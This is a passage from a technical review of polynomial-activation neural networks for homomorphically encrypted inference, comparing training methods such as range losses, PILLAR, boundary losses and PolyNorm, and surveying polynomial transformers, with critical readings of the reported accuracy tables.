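Experiments on PolyKervNets distinguish the forward failure from the backward one more clearly. Instead of using activation functions, a PolyKervNet raises the result of each convolution to a power, computing (*w*·*x* + *c*)^*d* + *b*, where *w* holds the weights, *x* is a patch of the image, and *c* and *b* are constants. *PolyKervNets* (Aremu, 2022) reported minimal loss of accuracy on many image tasks with versions of ResNet-18 and VGG-16.

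Aremu's follow-up, *Regularized PolyKervNets*, was less encouraging. It first converted copies of networks with random weights to polynomial form, then ran one forward pass through each original and its copy on the same random input. No training took place, so gradients played no part. In a small convolutional network, the mean squared difference between the two outputs was 2.2 at degree 2, 9.7 at degree 3 and 85 at degree 4. ResNet-50 overflowed at all three degrees. The pattern was erratic, as one might expect with random weights. ResNet-18 overflowed at degrees 2 and 3 but not at degree 4, and VGG-11 had exactly the same small error at every degree, possibly because its values had shrunk to almost nothing.

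Aremu then trained the networks from scratch on CIFAR-10. He chose the settings to compare the networks, not to get high scores, so the ReLU baselines are weak too.

| Network | ReLU | Degree 2 | Degree 3 | Degree 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 53.04% | 52.19% | 51.36% | 43.07% |
| LeNet | 53.67% | 49.13% | 39.30% | overflow |
| VGG-11 | 73.86% | 71.43% | overflow | overflow |
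| VGG-16 | 73.68% | 71.07% | overflow | overflow |
| ResNet-18 | 66.60% | 66.38% | overflow | overflow |
| ResNet-32 | 63.55% | overflow | overflow | overflow |
| ResNet-50 | 47.22% | overflow | overflow | overflow |

Increasing either depth or degree makes training more likely to fail, as the recursion predicts. The failure is abrupt. At degree 2, ResNet-18 is 0.22 points less accurate than with ReLU, and ResNet-32 cannot be trained at all. If quadratics were simply too weak for the task, accuracy should fall gradually as the networks change. When training started from pretrained weights, ResNet-18 at degree 2 was again the only polynomial network that could be trained.

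### The *Sisyphus* study

The most discouraging results came from Garimella and colleagues in 2021. They tried four ways of removing every ReLU:

1. Put a polynomial into a trained network in place of ReLU, and leave the weights alone.
2. Train the network with polynomial activations in the ordinary way.
3. Train a quadratic network one layer at a time to imitate the layers of a ReLU network, instead of training it to classify. They called this method QuaIL.
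4. Normalise the values in each layer by their minimum and maximum, so that they stay where the polynomial is well behaved.

The networks tested ranged from small ones on MNIST, where squaring worked, to ResNets on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. On the harder tasks, even the strongest method lost a lot of accuracy.

| Network | Dataset | ReLU | Polynomial | Loss in points |
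|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 | 74.39% | 65.17% | 9.22 |
| ResNet-18 | Tiny-ImageNet | 61.59% | 49.45% | 12.14 |
| ResNet-32 | CIFAR-100 | 67.83% | 19.86% | 47.97 |

ResNet-18 lost accuracy but did learn the task, so Diaa and colleagues slightly overstated the failure when they later summarised the study as having failed beyond 11 layers. ResNet-32 came much closer to collapse, but it is also far narrower than ResNet-18, so depth may not explain the whole difference.

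The min-max method shows why stable training was not enough. During training, the software rescales each batch by its true minimum and maximum, so every value lies inside the chosen interval, whatever the weights are. At inference, Garimella and colleagues had to use running averages of the training minimums and maximums instead. New inputs can then fall outside the interval, as with SMART-PAF's fixed scales. For example, an image whose largest value is twice the average maximum falls well outside, and the following layers magnify the excess.

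Garimella and colleagues concluded that a stable network would need a true maximum function at inference. This requirement nearly defeats the purpose of a low-degree network, because approximating a maximum well takes high-degree polynomials.

Their reasoning holds if the aim is a guarantee for every possible input. But a network can reach good accuracy without that guarantee, as long as its values rarely leave the interval. Diaa and colleagues penalised out-of-range values during training and used no maximum at inference. Their ResNet-32 reached 67.8% on CIFAR-100, against 68.4% with ReLU. The comparison is imperfect because they used degree 4 where *Sisyphus* used quadratics, but the two extra degrees are unlikely to explain the jump from 19.86% to 67.8%.

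### Optimisation or expressive power

The early pessimism about deep polynomial networks combined two claims, that gradient descent could not find good weights and that such weights might not exist. Nearly all the failures in these experiments support the first claim. Aremu later trained PolyKervNets based on ResNet-32 and ResNet-50, using smaller learning rates and an extra learnable scale factor in each layer. The scale factor adds little or nothing to what the network can represent, since the surrounding weights could produce the same scaling. The earlier overflows are therefore weak evidence about the limits of the architecture.

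Wang and colleagues reach the same conclusion from much deeper networks, of just under 200 layers. In one test, they started each layer's contribution at full strength instead of scaling it down. The network could still represent the same functions, but it did not converge until late in training and ended 12.8 points lower.

On the second claim, Kidger and Lyons's theorem shows that deep networks face no limit in principle, but they chose not to work out how the required depth grows with precision. In *On the Expressive Power of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks*, Kileel, Trager and Bruna (2019) proposed measuring a fixed architecture by the dimension of the set of polynomials it can produce. For example, a network with ten inputs and one hidden layer of squaring neurons, without constant terms, produces quadratics in ten variables, which have 55 free coefficients in general. With five hidden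 neurons, the set has dimension 40, so the network cannot produce most quadratics, but with ten it can produce all of them.

Such counts can show that a network is too small, but not whether the polynomials it cannot represent matter for recognising images. Al Hossain and Rahman's results give a rough idea of how much they matter. Once training was stable, raising the degree of each activation in a ResNet-18 from 2 to 8 improved accuracy from 89% to 91% on CIFAR-10 and from 63% to 66% on CIFAR-100. If all of that gain came from expressive power, the limits of quadratics lowered accuracy there by two or three points, far less than the losses in *Sisyphus*.

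Instability and limited expressive power are partly related problems. According to Wang and colleagues, earlier designers of polynomial networks avoided instability by making the networks shallow and wide. This kept the values under control but also kept the total degree low, so some of those networks may have lacked expressive power because nobody could train deeper ones.

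## Training methods that keep activations in range, and the accuracy they reach

Several training methods now make deep polynomial networks work, as we would expect if these networks had failed mainly because gradient descent could not find good weights. Most of the methods add a penalty to the training loss that grows when the inputs to an activation get too large. Xie and colleagues instead normalise each image separately, using a polynomial normalisation layer. With these methods, even networks of more than 100 layers train without overflowing. Some of the papers also report that their networks match the accuracy of standard ones, but those claims are weaker because they depend heavily on which standard network the researchers chose for comparison.

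### Shrinking the range first

Baruch and colleagues start from a trained standard network and convert it in stages. In large networks the inputs to an activation can run into the hundreds. By Bernstein's result, the best polynomial of degree 18 misses ReLU by about 3 on [−400, 400], but by only about 0.08 on [−10, 10]. So before replacing any activation, they train the network to work with smaller numbers. Their loss is

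loss = *CE* + *w*·*rl*, where *rl* = ‖(‖*x*¹‖_p, …, ‖*x*^L‖_p)‖_q

*CE* is cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, and *x*^i contains the inputs to the *i*-th of *L* activation layers. The range loss *rl* usually has *p* = ∞, so only the largest absolute input in each layer counts. The choice of *q* determines how *rl* combines these values across layers. If the largest absolute inputs in three layers are 40, 25 and 10, *rl* is 75 for *q* = 1 (their sum), 48.2 for *q* = 2 and 40 for *q* = ∞ (their maximum).

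The conversion has four steps:

1. Fine-tune the standard network with the range loss until the inputs to its activations are small and its accuracy is still acceptable.
2. Run it on training images held back for this purpose, and estimate the input range of each layer.
3. Fit a separate polynomial to each activation over its own range.
4. Fine-tune the resulting polynomial network, still with the range loss.

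The weight *w* is between 0.0001 and 0.001 in the first step, when the ranges are still large, and between 0.01 and 0.1 in the last step.

With polynomials of degree 18, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 80.86% to 76.20% for ResNet-50, from 81.88% to 77.00% for ResNet-101, and from 82.10% to 79.09% for ConvNeXt-Tiny. On Places365, a dataset of scene photographs, ResNet-50 lost only 0.40 points. Some of these losses came from changes other than the activations. Baruch and colleagues also had to replace max-pooling and layer normalisation, and they report that the new normalisation lowered ConvNeXt's accuracy.

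Degree 18 is well above the 2 to 4 that defines a low-degree network. On CIFAR-10, however, ConvNeXt-Tiny's accuracy fell only from 97.84% to 97.34% at degree 8 and to 97.03% at degree 4. ConvNeXt is easier to convert because it uses the smoother GELU and has one activation per block, while ResNet-50 has three.

The ResNet results on CIFAR-10 look even better, but they are too doubtful to count as evidence of parity. ResNet-50 goes from 99.58% to 99.50%, and the 99.58% baseline is hard to believe. It would put an ordinary ResNet-50 level with the best scores of far larger networks, and 1.7 points above ConvNeXt-Tiny, its modernised successor.

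### A polynomial CLIP

Baruch and colleagues also converted the image encoder of CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million captioned images to match pictures with text. CLIP can perform zero-shot classification, which means classifying images from a dataset it was never trained on, by picking the class whose written description best matches the picture. OpenAI has not released the training data, so Baruch and colleagues adapted the encoder, a variant of ResNet-50, by fine-tuning it on ImageNet alone. They left its last layer, which uses attention, unchanged and assigned it to the client's computer.

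The encoder was tested in two ways. The zero-shot test relies on the match between images and text. The linear probe trains a linear classifier on the encoder's outputs without using the text.

| Dataset | Zero-shot, original | Zero-shot, polynomial | Linear probe, original | Linear probe, polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 75.6% | 73.3% | 88.7% | 89.28% |
| CIFAR-100 | 41.6% | 38.4% | 70.3% | 67.71% |
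| STL10 | 94.3% | 90.7% | 96.6% | 96.96% |
| Pets | 85.4% | 73.9% | 88.2% | 90.62% |

The largest drop in the table is 11.5 points on Pets, a set of cat and dog breeds. Either the polynomials or the fine-tuning could have caused it, since fine-tuning on ImageNet alone can damage CLIP's zero-shot ability, whatever the activations are. If the polynomials were the cause, the drop would be alarming, because it would suggest that they damage general abilities more than benchmark scores. Baruch and colleagues don't report fine-tuning the original encoder on ImageNet in the same way, which would be needed to separate the two causes.

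With a linear probe, the polynomial encoder's outputs separate the breeds slightly better than the original's, so the information is still there, but its match with the text has deteriorated. This suggests that the fine-tuning is responsible. The evidence is not conclusive, because ImageNet contains more than a hundred dog breeds, which may alone have improved the probe score.

### A steep penalty outside a fixed range

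Diaa and colleagues fix the range in advance and train from scratch. Their method, PILLAR, uses the degree-4 polynomial from the earlier example, which they fitted on [−5, 5]. It adds a penalty for every input *x* to an activation:

loss = *CE* + (β/*K*)·Σ (*x*/4.8)¹⁰

Here *K* is the number of activation layers, and β is usually 0.00005. The tenth power makes the penalty negligible inside the range and severe outside it. An input of 2.4 adds 0.001 to the sum, an input of 6 adds about 9, and an input of 9.6 adds 1,024. The penalty becomes significant at 4.8, which leaves a small buffer because the polynomial is accurate up to 5.

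The penalty takes time to bring inputs into range, and an untrained network would overflow before then. During training, the software therefore clips each input to [−5, 5] before applying the polynomial. It computes the penalty on the unclipped value, because clipping removes the excess that the penalty is meant to reduce. Inference doesn't use clipping, so the network must have learned to keep its inputs in range by then.

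The penalty can also become very large early in training. An input of 48 would add 10¹⁰ to the sum, or 500,000 after multiplying by β. Diaa and colleagues avoid this with a warm-up over the first four epochs. The exponent starts at 4 and β starts at a hundredth of its final value, so the same input contributes 0.005 in the first epoch. They report that a network trained without the penalty, the clipping or the warm-up has unacceptable accuracy.

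The CIFAR results come from training each network five times, with the same configuration for the ReLU versions. Replacing ReLU with polynomials lowered ResNet-18's accuracy from 94.7% to 93.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 76.6% to 74.9% on CIFAR-100. ResNet-110's accuracy fell from 92.8% to 91.4% on CIFAR-10. ResNet-110 has 109 activations in a row and therefore a total degree of up to 4¹⁰⁹, so even an extremely high total degree doesn't prevent training as long as the values stay in range.

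Networks without skip connections lost more accuracy. VGG-16 fell from 70.9% to 66.3% on CIFAR-100, and a small seven-layer network fell from 91.2% to 88.1% on CIFAR-10. Both VGG versions used average pooling, so replacing max-pooling can't explain that drop. Perhaps skip connections help by carrying values past each activation unchanged, which makes the activation's exact shape less important. If so, designers who remove skip connections to speed up encrypted inference are making accuracy harder to preserve in a polynomial network.

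Diaa and colleagues trained a single ResNet-50 on ImageNet. It reached 77.7% accuracy, against 80.8% for a standard network. A higher-degree polynomial raised this to 79.2% (they tried degrees up to 8), but they couldn't use that network because their cryptographic protocol works with 64-bit numbers, which are not precise enough for the higher powers. This limit doesn't apply without encryption, so 79.2% is the better guide to what polynomials of moderate degree can do.

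### An exponential penalty with clipped gradients

The boundary loss of Al Hossain and Rahman is steeper still. For the inputs *X*_ij to activation layer *i*, it is

*L*_i = average over *j* of ( e^max(|*X*_ij| − α*B*, 0) − 1 )

and the total loss is *CE* + λ·Σ*L*_i, with λ = 1,000. The polynomial fits ReLU on [−*B*, *B*], and α determines where the penalty begins. Higher degrees get more of a buffer, with α = 1 for degree 2, 0.75 for degree 4 and 0.5 above that. With *B* = 20 and α = 0.75, the penalty begins at 15. An input of 16 contributes about 1.7 before averaging, an input of 20 contributes 147, and an input of 25 contributes 22,000.

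Such a steep penalty creates huge gradients of its own. Al Hossain and Rahman therefore limit the length of the gradient *g* to a maximum *c*, usually between 0.5 and 1:

*g*′ = *g* / max(1, ‖*g*‖/*c*)

Gradient clipping shrinks any gradient longer than *c* to length *c* and leaves shorter ones unchanged. The version used here is standard, except that it exempts the learned scale and shift of batch normalisation. When those were clipped as well, the batch normalisation layers could not adapt quickly enough and their running statistics drifted. On CIFAR-10, this made many degree-2 runs diverge and training at degree 8 collapse completely.

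With both techniques, polynomials of degree 8 matched ReLU's 91% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and beat ReLU on CIFAR-100, by 66% to 64%. Outside image recognition, the method matched ReLU's 76% at degree 8 when recognising activities from wrist sensors, and it came within a percentage point of ReLU's 97% when recognising spoken commands, where training was stable even at degree 22.

Al Hossain and Rahman's CIFAR-100 result is weak evidence that polynomial networks can match standard ones. Their polynomial ResNet-18 beat a standard ResNet-18 that performed poorly, and it might still fall behind if both were trained well. For comparison, Diaa and colleagues' ResNet-18 reached 76.6% with ReLU and 74.9% with polynomials. Al Hossain and Rahman also don't report the spread across runs for their scores, and some runs diverged even with the full method.

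### Quadratic activations on a narrow range

In *PAPER*, Chielle, Alam and colleagues (2025) lowered the polynomial degree to 2 in networks of up to 32 layers. They kept PILLAR's clipping and used a similar warm-up, but narrowed the range to [−2, 2].

The best quadratic for ReLU shows why a narrow range helps. Stretched to [−*B*, *B*], it becomes

*x*/2 + *x*²/(2*B*) + *B*/16

In a batch-normalised network, most inputs lie between −2 and 2. Over that interval, the slope of this quadratic runs from −0.5 to 1.5 if *B* is 2, but only from 0.35 to 0.65 if *B* is 13, the value that Al Hossain and Rahman used for degree 2 on CIFAR-10. The wider fit is almost a straight line for most inputs, which makes training safer but removes most of the nonlinearity that the network needs. When Chielle and colleagues widened the range from 2 to 10 for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 93.50% to 91.25%.

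A narrow range leaves more inputs outside, so the penalty has more work to do. For the inputs *z*_l to the activations in layer *l*, it is

ζ·(1/*L*)·Σ ‖*z*_l − clip(*z*_l)‖₂

where clip moves every value to the nearest point in [−2, 2] and ζ is 0.001. Suppose a layer has the inputs 1, 5 and −6. Clipping gives 1, 2 and −2, the differences are 0, 3 and −4, and their combined length is 5.

This penalty grows in proportion to the excess, so its gradient with respect to the inputs always has length 1. It therefore pulls back an input far out of range no harder than one slightly out, and it doesn't cause the gradient explosions that Al Hossain and Rahman had to suppress. The penalty is still essential, because with ζ at 0.00001 or less, the same ResNet-18's accuracy fell to between 11% and 15%, not far above guessing.

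Chielle and colleagues trained every network ten times. Their quadratic networks scored an average of 1.84 points below the ReLU versions across VGG-16 and three ResNets on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. In the same tests, PILLAR lost 6.54 points at its usual degree of 4 and 7.99 when Chielle and colleagues adapted it to degree 2. This comparison probably overstates the newer method's advantage, because PILLAR lost about 2 points on average in Diaa and colleagues' own CIFAR experiments. Some of the difference between the two PILLAR results may come from Tiny-ImageNet, which Diaa and colleagues did not use, and some may come from tuning, since they adjusted several settings for each network.

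*PAPER*, by Chielle and colleagues, also claims accuracy on a par with ReLU, but it compares the averaged outputs of two or four quadratic networks with a single ReLU network. This is reasonable under encryption, because the extra networks fit into unused ciphertext slots and add no time. It is not a fair measure of the accuracy lost by using polynomials, because averaging improves ReLU networks too. The relevant figure for that is the 1.84-point gap between single networks. An ensemble also means that anyone who wants to read the weights has several networks to analyse.

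After training these networks, a designer can merge batch normalisation into the neighbouring layer. If the normalisation computes *b*₁*x* + *b*₀ and the activation computes *c*₂*x*² + *c*₁*x* + *c*₀, together they compute a quadratic in *x* with leading coefficient *b*₁²*c*₂. Chielle and colleagues do this to save levels without changing the output. The merged network is a stack of weighted sums and quadratics, which matters for analysis.

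### Normalising each image with a polynomial

Penalties teach a network to keep typical inputs in range. Xie and colleagues wanted a layer that would also rein in an unusual input at inference. Their system, ULD-Net, normalises each image by its own mean and variance:

Norm[*x*] = (*x* − E[*x*]) / √Var[*x*]

An image with too much variance then can't start the runaway growth described earlier. The mean and the variance are both polynomials in *x*, so the inverse square root is the only part that isn't a polynomial.

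Let *V* be the average variance that the layer saw in training, and let *v* = Var[*x*]/*V* be the variance of the current image relative to that average. Then

Norm[*x*] = ((*x* − E[*x*]) / √*V*) · (1/√*v*)

*V* is a stored constant, so only 1/√*v* needs a substitute, and only for values of *v* around 1. Xie and colleagues use a quadratic with its minimum at some point *k* above 1:

*q*(*v*) = *a*(*v* − *k*)² + *c*

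They require it to have the same value and the same slope as 1/√*v* at *v* = 1:

*a*(1 − *k*)² + *c* = 1

2*a*(1 − *k*) = −1/2

The second equation gives *a* = 1/(4(*k* − 1)), and the first then gives *c* = (5 − *k*)/4. *q* stays positive only if *k* is below 5.

They also want *q*(*v*) never to exceed 1/√*v* for any *v* up to *k*, because then no image in that range can leave the layer with a variance above 1. It is enough to check this at *v* = *k*, where it requires (5 − *k*)√*k* ≤ 4, or *k* ≥ 2.438. A small *k* fits the inverse square root better, and a large one protects against a wider range of images. Xie and colleagues settled on *k* = 4:

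PolyNorm[*x*] = ((*x* − E[*x*]) / √*V*) · ((*v* − 4)²/12 + 1/4)

The paper's formula contains another constant, μ, but it cancels. The output variance is *v*·*q*(*v*)², whereas exact normalisation always makes it 1 and stored constants leave it at *v*.

| Relative variance of the image | After stored constants | After PolyNorm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.25 |
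| 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 10 | 10 | 106 |

PolyNorm overcorrects harmlessly when *v* is at most 4. It amplifies the excess when *v* is above 7, and then does worse than stored constants. Images with *v* this high were extremely rare in Xie and colleagues' measurements on ImageNet. To keep them rare, the training loss includes two small penalties, 0.001 times the average of *v* and 0.01 times the average of (*v* − 1)².

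Training uses exact normalisation for the first epoch, to get a reasonable starting value for *V*, and then switches to PolyNorm. From then on, the network trains with the same operations it uses at inference, which avoids the mismatch that made min-max normalisation fail in *Sisyphus*.

Xie and colleagues describe their ResNet-18 as a degree-2 network, but they count only the activations. In PolyNorm, *x* − E[*x*] has degree 1 and *q*(*v*) has degree 4, because *v* is quadratic in *x*. The layer therefore has degree 5, or degree 10 when a quadratic activation follows it. Each output also depends on every value in the layer through *v*, and merging PolyNorm with neighbouring weights cannot remove this dependence. PolyNorm adds little computation under encryption, but the networks of Chielle and colleagues are much simpler for weight-based analysis.

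### Do polynomial networks match standard ones?

ULD-Net makes the strongest claims of matching the original networks' accuracy. On ImageNet, its ResNet-18 scored 69.79%, against 69.76% for the original. The method also worked on vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them like tokens. With cubic activations and a polynomial form of attention, ViT-Small scored 76.7%, against 76.5% for the original, and ViT-Base scored 75.2%, against 75.3%.

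The ResNet-18 difference is 15 of the 50,000 validation images, and Xie and colleagues report no repeated runs, so it can't show which network is better. A bigger problem is that they trained their polynomial network for 300 epochs, while the ReLU network's 69.76% comes from PyTorch's published weights, which were trained with a 90-epoch recipe. A ReLU network trained for 300 epochs would probably score higher. The result does show that a ResNet-18 with quadratic activations can match a conventionally trained one on ImageNet, which Garimella and colleagues could not achieve even on much smaller datasets.

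Other results in the same paper suggest that parity may not hold against a stronger baseline. VanillaNet is a deliberately simple convolutional architecture with few layers.

| Network | Original | Degree 2 | Degree 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VanillaNet-5 | 72.49% | 72.43% | not reported |
| VanillaNet-6 | 76.36% | 74.25% | 76.03% |
| VanillaNet-7 | 77.98% | 74.91% | 76.40% |

With degree-2 activations, the accuracy gap between the polynomial network and the original grows from 0.06 to 3.07 points as the original's accuracy rises. Degree 3 recovers about half of the loss in VanillaNet-7, so quadratics were probably too weak for that network. With so few layers, the total degree stays low, and each activation has to contribute more than it would in a ResNet. The small number of layers can't be the whole explanation, though, because VanillaNet-5 has the fewest and lost almost nothing.

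The vision transformer baselines are weak for their size. ViT-Base has about 86 million parameters, roughly four times as many as ViT-Small, but scores lower. The polynomial versions show the same reversal as the standard ones, so polynomials are not the cause. The most likely cause is overfitting, since large vision transformers tend to do badly when trained on ImageNet alone unless the training varies the images heavily. DeiT, a 2021 training recipe that does this, brought the standard ViT-Small to 79.8% and ViT-Base to 81.8%. Xie and colleagues took their baselines from a 2021 paper by Heo and colleagues instead of training their own. Matching a ViT-Base at 75.3% is therefore little evidence that a polynomial network could match one at 81.8%.

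For ResNet-50, by contrast, the choice of baseline makes the polynomial networks' losses look larger. Baruch and colleagues compare their networks with a standard ResNet-50 at about 80.8%, as do Diaa and colleagues. That is the score of PyTorch's newer weights. PyTorch also distributes older weights for the same architecture that score 76.1%, and the two sets differ only in how PyTorch's developers trained them. This difference of almost 5 points is larger than the 3.1 points that Diaa and colleagues' degree-4 network lost, so their network beats the older weights. It also beats Baruch and colleagues' degree-18 network by 1.5 points, which suggests that the training method mattered more than the degree in that case.

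The best-controlled comparisons are on the smaller datasets, where Diaa and colleagues and Chielle and colleagues ran every network several times. In their experiments, low-degree activations lowered accuracy by around 1 to 2 points for most ResNets, and by up to 4.6 points for networks without skip connections. Xie and colleagues report the best polynomial score for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, 78.81%, which is higher than those experiments would suggest. It is about 1 point above their own ReLU baseline and 2 points above Diaa and colleagues' baseline. This would be the strongest evidence that polynomial networks can match ReLU networks if they had reported several runs and an equally long training schedule for the ReLU version. On ImageNet, none of the five groups compared a polynomial network with an equally trained standard one over repeated runs, so the gap there is still unknown.

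In the following table, "degree" refers to the activation alone, and a negative gap means that the polynomial network scored higher.

| Method | Network | Dataset | Degree | Baseline | Polynomial | Gap in points | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range loss | ConvNeXt-Tiny | CIFAR-10 | 4 | 97.84% | 97.03% | 0.81 | not reported |
| Range loss | ResNet-50 | Places365 | 18 | 55.00% | 54.60% | 0.40 | not reported |
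| Range loss | ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 18 | 80.86% | 76.20% | 4.66 | not reported |
| Range loss | ResNet-101 | ImageNet | 18 | 81.88% | 77.00% | 4.88 | not reported |
| Range loss | ConvNeXt-Tiny | ImageNet | 18 | 82.10% | 79.09% | 3.01 | not reported |
| PILLAR | ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 4 | 94.7% | 93.4% | 1.3 | 5 |
| PILLAR | ResNet-110 | CIFAR-10 | 4 | 92.8% | 91.4% | 1.4 | 5 |
| PILLAR | ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 | 4 | 76.6% | 74.9% | 1.7 | 5 |
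| PILLAR | ResNet-32 | CIFAR-100 | 4 | 68.4% | 67.8% | 0.6 | 5 |
| PILLAR | VGG-16 | CIFAR-100 | 4 | 70.9% | 66.3% | 4.6 | 5 |
| PILLAR | ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 4 | 80.8% | 77.7% | 3.1 | 1 |
| Boundary loss | ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 | 2 | 64% | 63% | 1 | not reported |
| Boundary loss | ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 | 8 | 64% | 66% | −2 | not reported |
| Clip-range penalty | VGG-16 and three ResNets | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet | 2 | average | average | 1.84 | 10 |
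| PolyNorm | ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 | 2 | 77.84% | 78.81% | −0.97 | not reported |
| PolyNorm | ResNet-18 | ImageNet | 2 | 69.76% | 69.79% | −0.03 | not reported |
| PolyNorm | VanillaNet-7 | ImageNet | 2 | 77.98% | 74.91% | 3.07 | not reported |
| PolyNorm | VanillaNet-7 | ImageNet | 3 | 77.98% | 76.40% | 1.58 | not reported |
| PolyNorm | ViT-Small | ImageNet | 3 | 76.5% | 76.7% | −0.2 | not reported |
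| PolyNorm | ViT-Base | ImageNet | 3 | 75.3% | 75.2% | 0.1 | not reported |

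## Polynomial transformers and language models under encryption

Nearly all the polynomial networks covered so far classify images. Most of them use batch normalisation, which is already a polynomial at inference, so the activation function was the main obstacle. Language models are transformers, which also need softmax and a normalisation step that depends on the current input. A few of their internal values are also very large. Some researchers have changed the architecture and trained new models, while others have kept a trained model and approximated its operations with high-degree polynomials.

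### What makes transformers harder

For each token, attention scores other tokens for relevance, and softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to 1:

softmax(*x*)_i = e^(*x*_i) / Σ_j e^(*x*_j)

A polynomial for ReLU has one input, but every softmax weight depends on all the scores. *CGF-Softmax* (2026), which proposes a substitute that takes less computation, attributes softmax's computational burden to the exponential and the division. Scores of 0 and 20 have exponentials of 1 and 485 million. Ordinary software avoids such large numbers by subtracting the largest score from every score, which leaves the weights unchanged, but finding the largest score requires comparisons. Division is difficult because 1/*x* grows without limit as *x* approaches zero.

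Layer normalisation needs the inverse square root of the variance of each token's values. Zimerman, Baruch and colleagues (2023), in *Converting Transformers to Polynomial Form for Secure Inference Over Homomorphic Encryption*, found variances between 1 and 10⁹ in the transformers they trained, far too wide a range for a practical polynomial to approximate the function. They tried batch normalisation instead, but their language models did not converge with it. The accuracy of Swin, a vision transformer in which they had also replaced softmax, fell from 59.4% to 39.0% on Tiny-ImageNet. Extra batch normalisation layers and a scaling factor brought Swin back to 59.1%, but no such remedy worked for the language models.

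The feed-forward layers of Llama, Meta's family of language models, use a gated activation, SiLU(*g*)·*u*, where *g* and *u* are two linear maps of the same input. Without the SiLU this would be a bilinear layer, so only the SiLU needs a substitute.

Finally, a few internal values are far larger than the rest. In *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML*, Park, Park and colleagues (2026) found that inputs to the normalisation layers of Llama-2-7B reached 2,244. A single value of that size raises the polynomial degree needed for every input.

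### Attention without softmax

Zimerman, Baruch and colleagues replaced softmax with an activation σ that acts on each score separately:

Attention = (1/√*L*) · σ(*QK*ᵀ/√*d*) · *V*

*Q* and *K* hold the queries and keys, vectors of length *d* whose products are the scores. *V* holds the information that attention passes on, and *L* is the number of tokens. *L* is visible to the server, so 1/√*L* is a constant. Without any such scaling, the weights of the language models exploded in the first epochs.

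Training with polynomial activations from the start was unstable, so they first trained with standard activations such as GELU. They then fine-tuned with Baruch and colleagues' range loss and a similar penalty on the largest variance in each normalisation layer. This reduced the largest variance from about 3,300 to 300, and the activation inputs from about 70 to 20. They put in the polynomials after this fine-tuning.

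They tested the language models on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and measured perplexity, which is e raised to the average negative log-probability that a model assigns to the correct next token. A model with a perplexity of 19 is about as uncertain as one choosing among 19 equally likely tokens, so lower perplexity is better.

| Stage | 6 layers, 53.3 million parameters | 12 layers, 95.8 million parameters |
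|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 18.98 | 16.89 |
| Softmax replaced | 19.07 | 16.98 |
| After range training | 19.15 | 17.15 |
| Polynomials in place | 19.89 | 18.91 |

Removing softmax barely reduced performance. More than 80% of the performance loss came from the last step, and Zimerman and colleagues expect that more accurate polynomials would recover most of it. The most likely cause is the inverse square root. Their vision transformers used batch normalisation, so they didn't need an inverse square root, and they lost at most 0.2 percentage points of accuracy in the last step. Overall, the vision transformers' accuracy fell from 73.4% to 70.8% on CIFAR-100 and from 59.4% to 58.9% on Tiny-ImageNet.

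Perplexity rose 5% with six layers and 12% with twelve. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but the difference is a discouraging sign for larger ones.

### PowerSoftmax and Gaussian kernels

The same group later built a much larger model. Zimerman, Adir and colleagues (2024), in *PowerSoftmax*, kept the division but replaced the exponential with an even power *p*:

PowerSoftmax(*x*)_j = *x*_j^*p* / Σ_i *x*_i^*p*

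For scores of 1, 2 and 3, softmax gives weights of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, and PowerSoftmax with *p* = 2 gives 0.07, 0.29 and 0.64. But for scores of −3, 1 and 2, softmax gives the first token a weight of 0.005, while PowerSoftmax gives it 0.64, the largest of the three, because squaring removes the sign. A model trained with PowerSoftmax therefore has to learn to give irrelevant tokens scores near zero, not strongly negative ones.

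High powers easily overflow or vanish during training. Dividing all the scores by the same number doesn't change the weights, so the training version divides them by the largest absolute score. The finished network can't compute that maximum, but it doesn't need to if a range loss has kept the scores small. To make the division easier to approximate, a constant such as 0.001 keeps the denominator away from zero, and the network divides by the mean of the powers instead of their sum so that the denominator's range doesn't grow with the length of the text.

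The largest model has 32 layers and 1.4 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as any earlier polynomial language model. According to Zimerman, Adir and colleagues, it reasons and learns from examples in the prompt about as well as a standard transformer of the same size. This is the best evidence so far that changing the attention mechanism need not ruin a language model, although the model is small by current standards.

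Rho, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Encryption-Friendly LLM Architecture*, removed the division too. Their attention weight depends on the distance between a query *q* and a key *k*, through a Gaussian kernel that Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) restate in *FELID*:

weight = exp(−‖*q* − *k*‖² / (2√*d*))

Expanding the square gives

weight = exp(*q*·*k*/√*d*) · exp(−‖*q*‖²/(2√*d*)) · exp(−‖*k*‖²/(2√*d*))

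The first factor is the numerator of softmax. The other two shrink it so that the weight never exceeds 1, which removes the need to subtract a maximum. However, the weights may not sum to 1. Rho and colleagues designed the model for private fine-tuning, in which the server adapts it to a client's encrypted data by training small added matrices. Experiments with this design have been small. Zhang and colleagues, who kept the architecture and sped up the encrypted computation, fine-tuned a two-layer model.

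*CGF-Softmax* criticizes such replacements. It lists the activation-based attention and the Gaussian kernel among methods that lose accuracy, and reports substantial losses for replacements on large-scale image classification and harder language tasks. It also argues that the division remaining in PowerSoftmax limits the gain in speed. The paper proposes a competing method, but its criticisms agree with the 12-layer result above.

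The alternative that *CGF-Softmax* proposes keeps the exponential and estimates the denominator from the statistics of the scores. For *n* scores, each weight is

exp(*x*_i − *K* − ln *n*), where *K* ≈ mean + variance/2

For scores of 1, 2 and 3, this gives 0.09, 0.24 and 0.65, close to the softmax values. The reported accuracy loss is under 1% for vision transformers on ImageNet and for Llama-3.2-1B on three text classification tasks.

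### Copying softmax by repeated doubling

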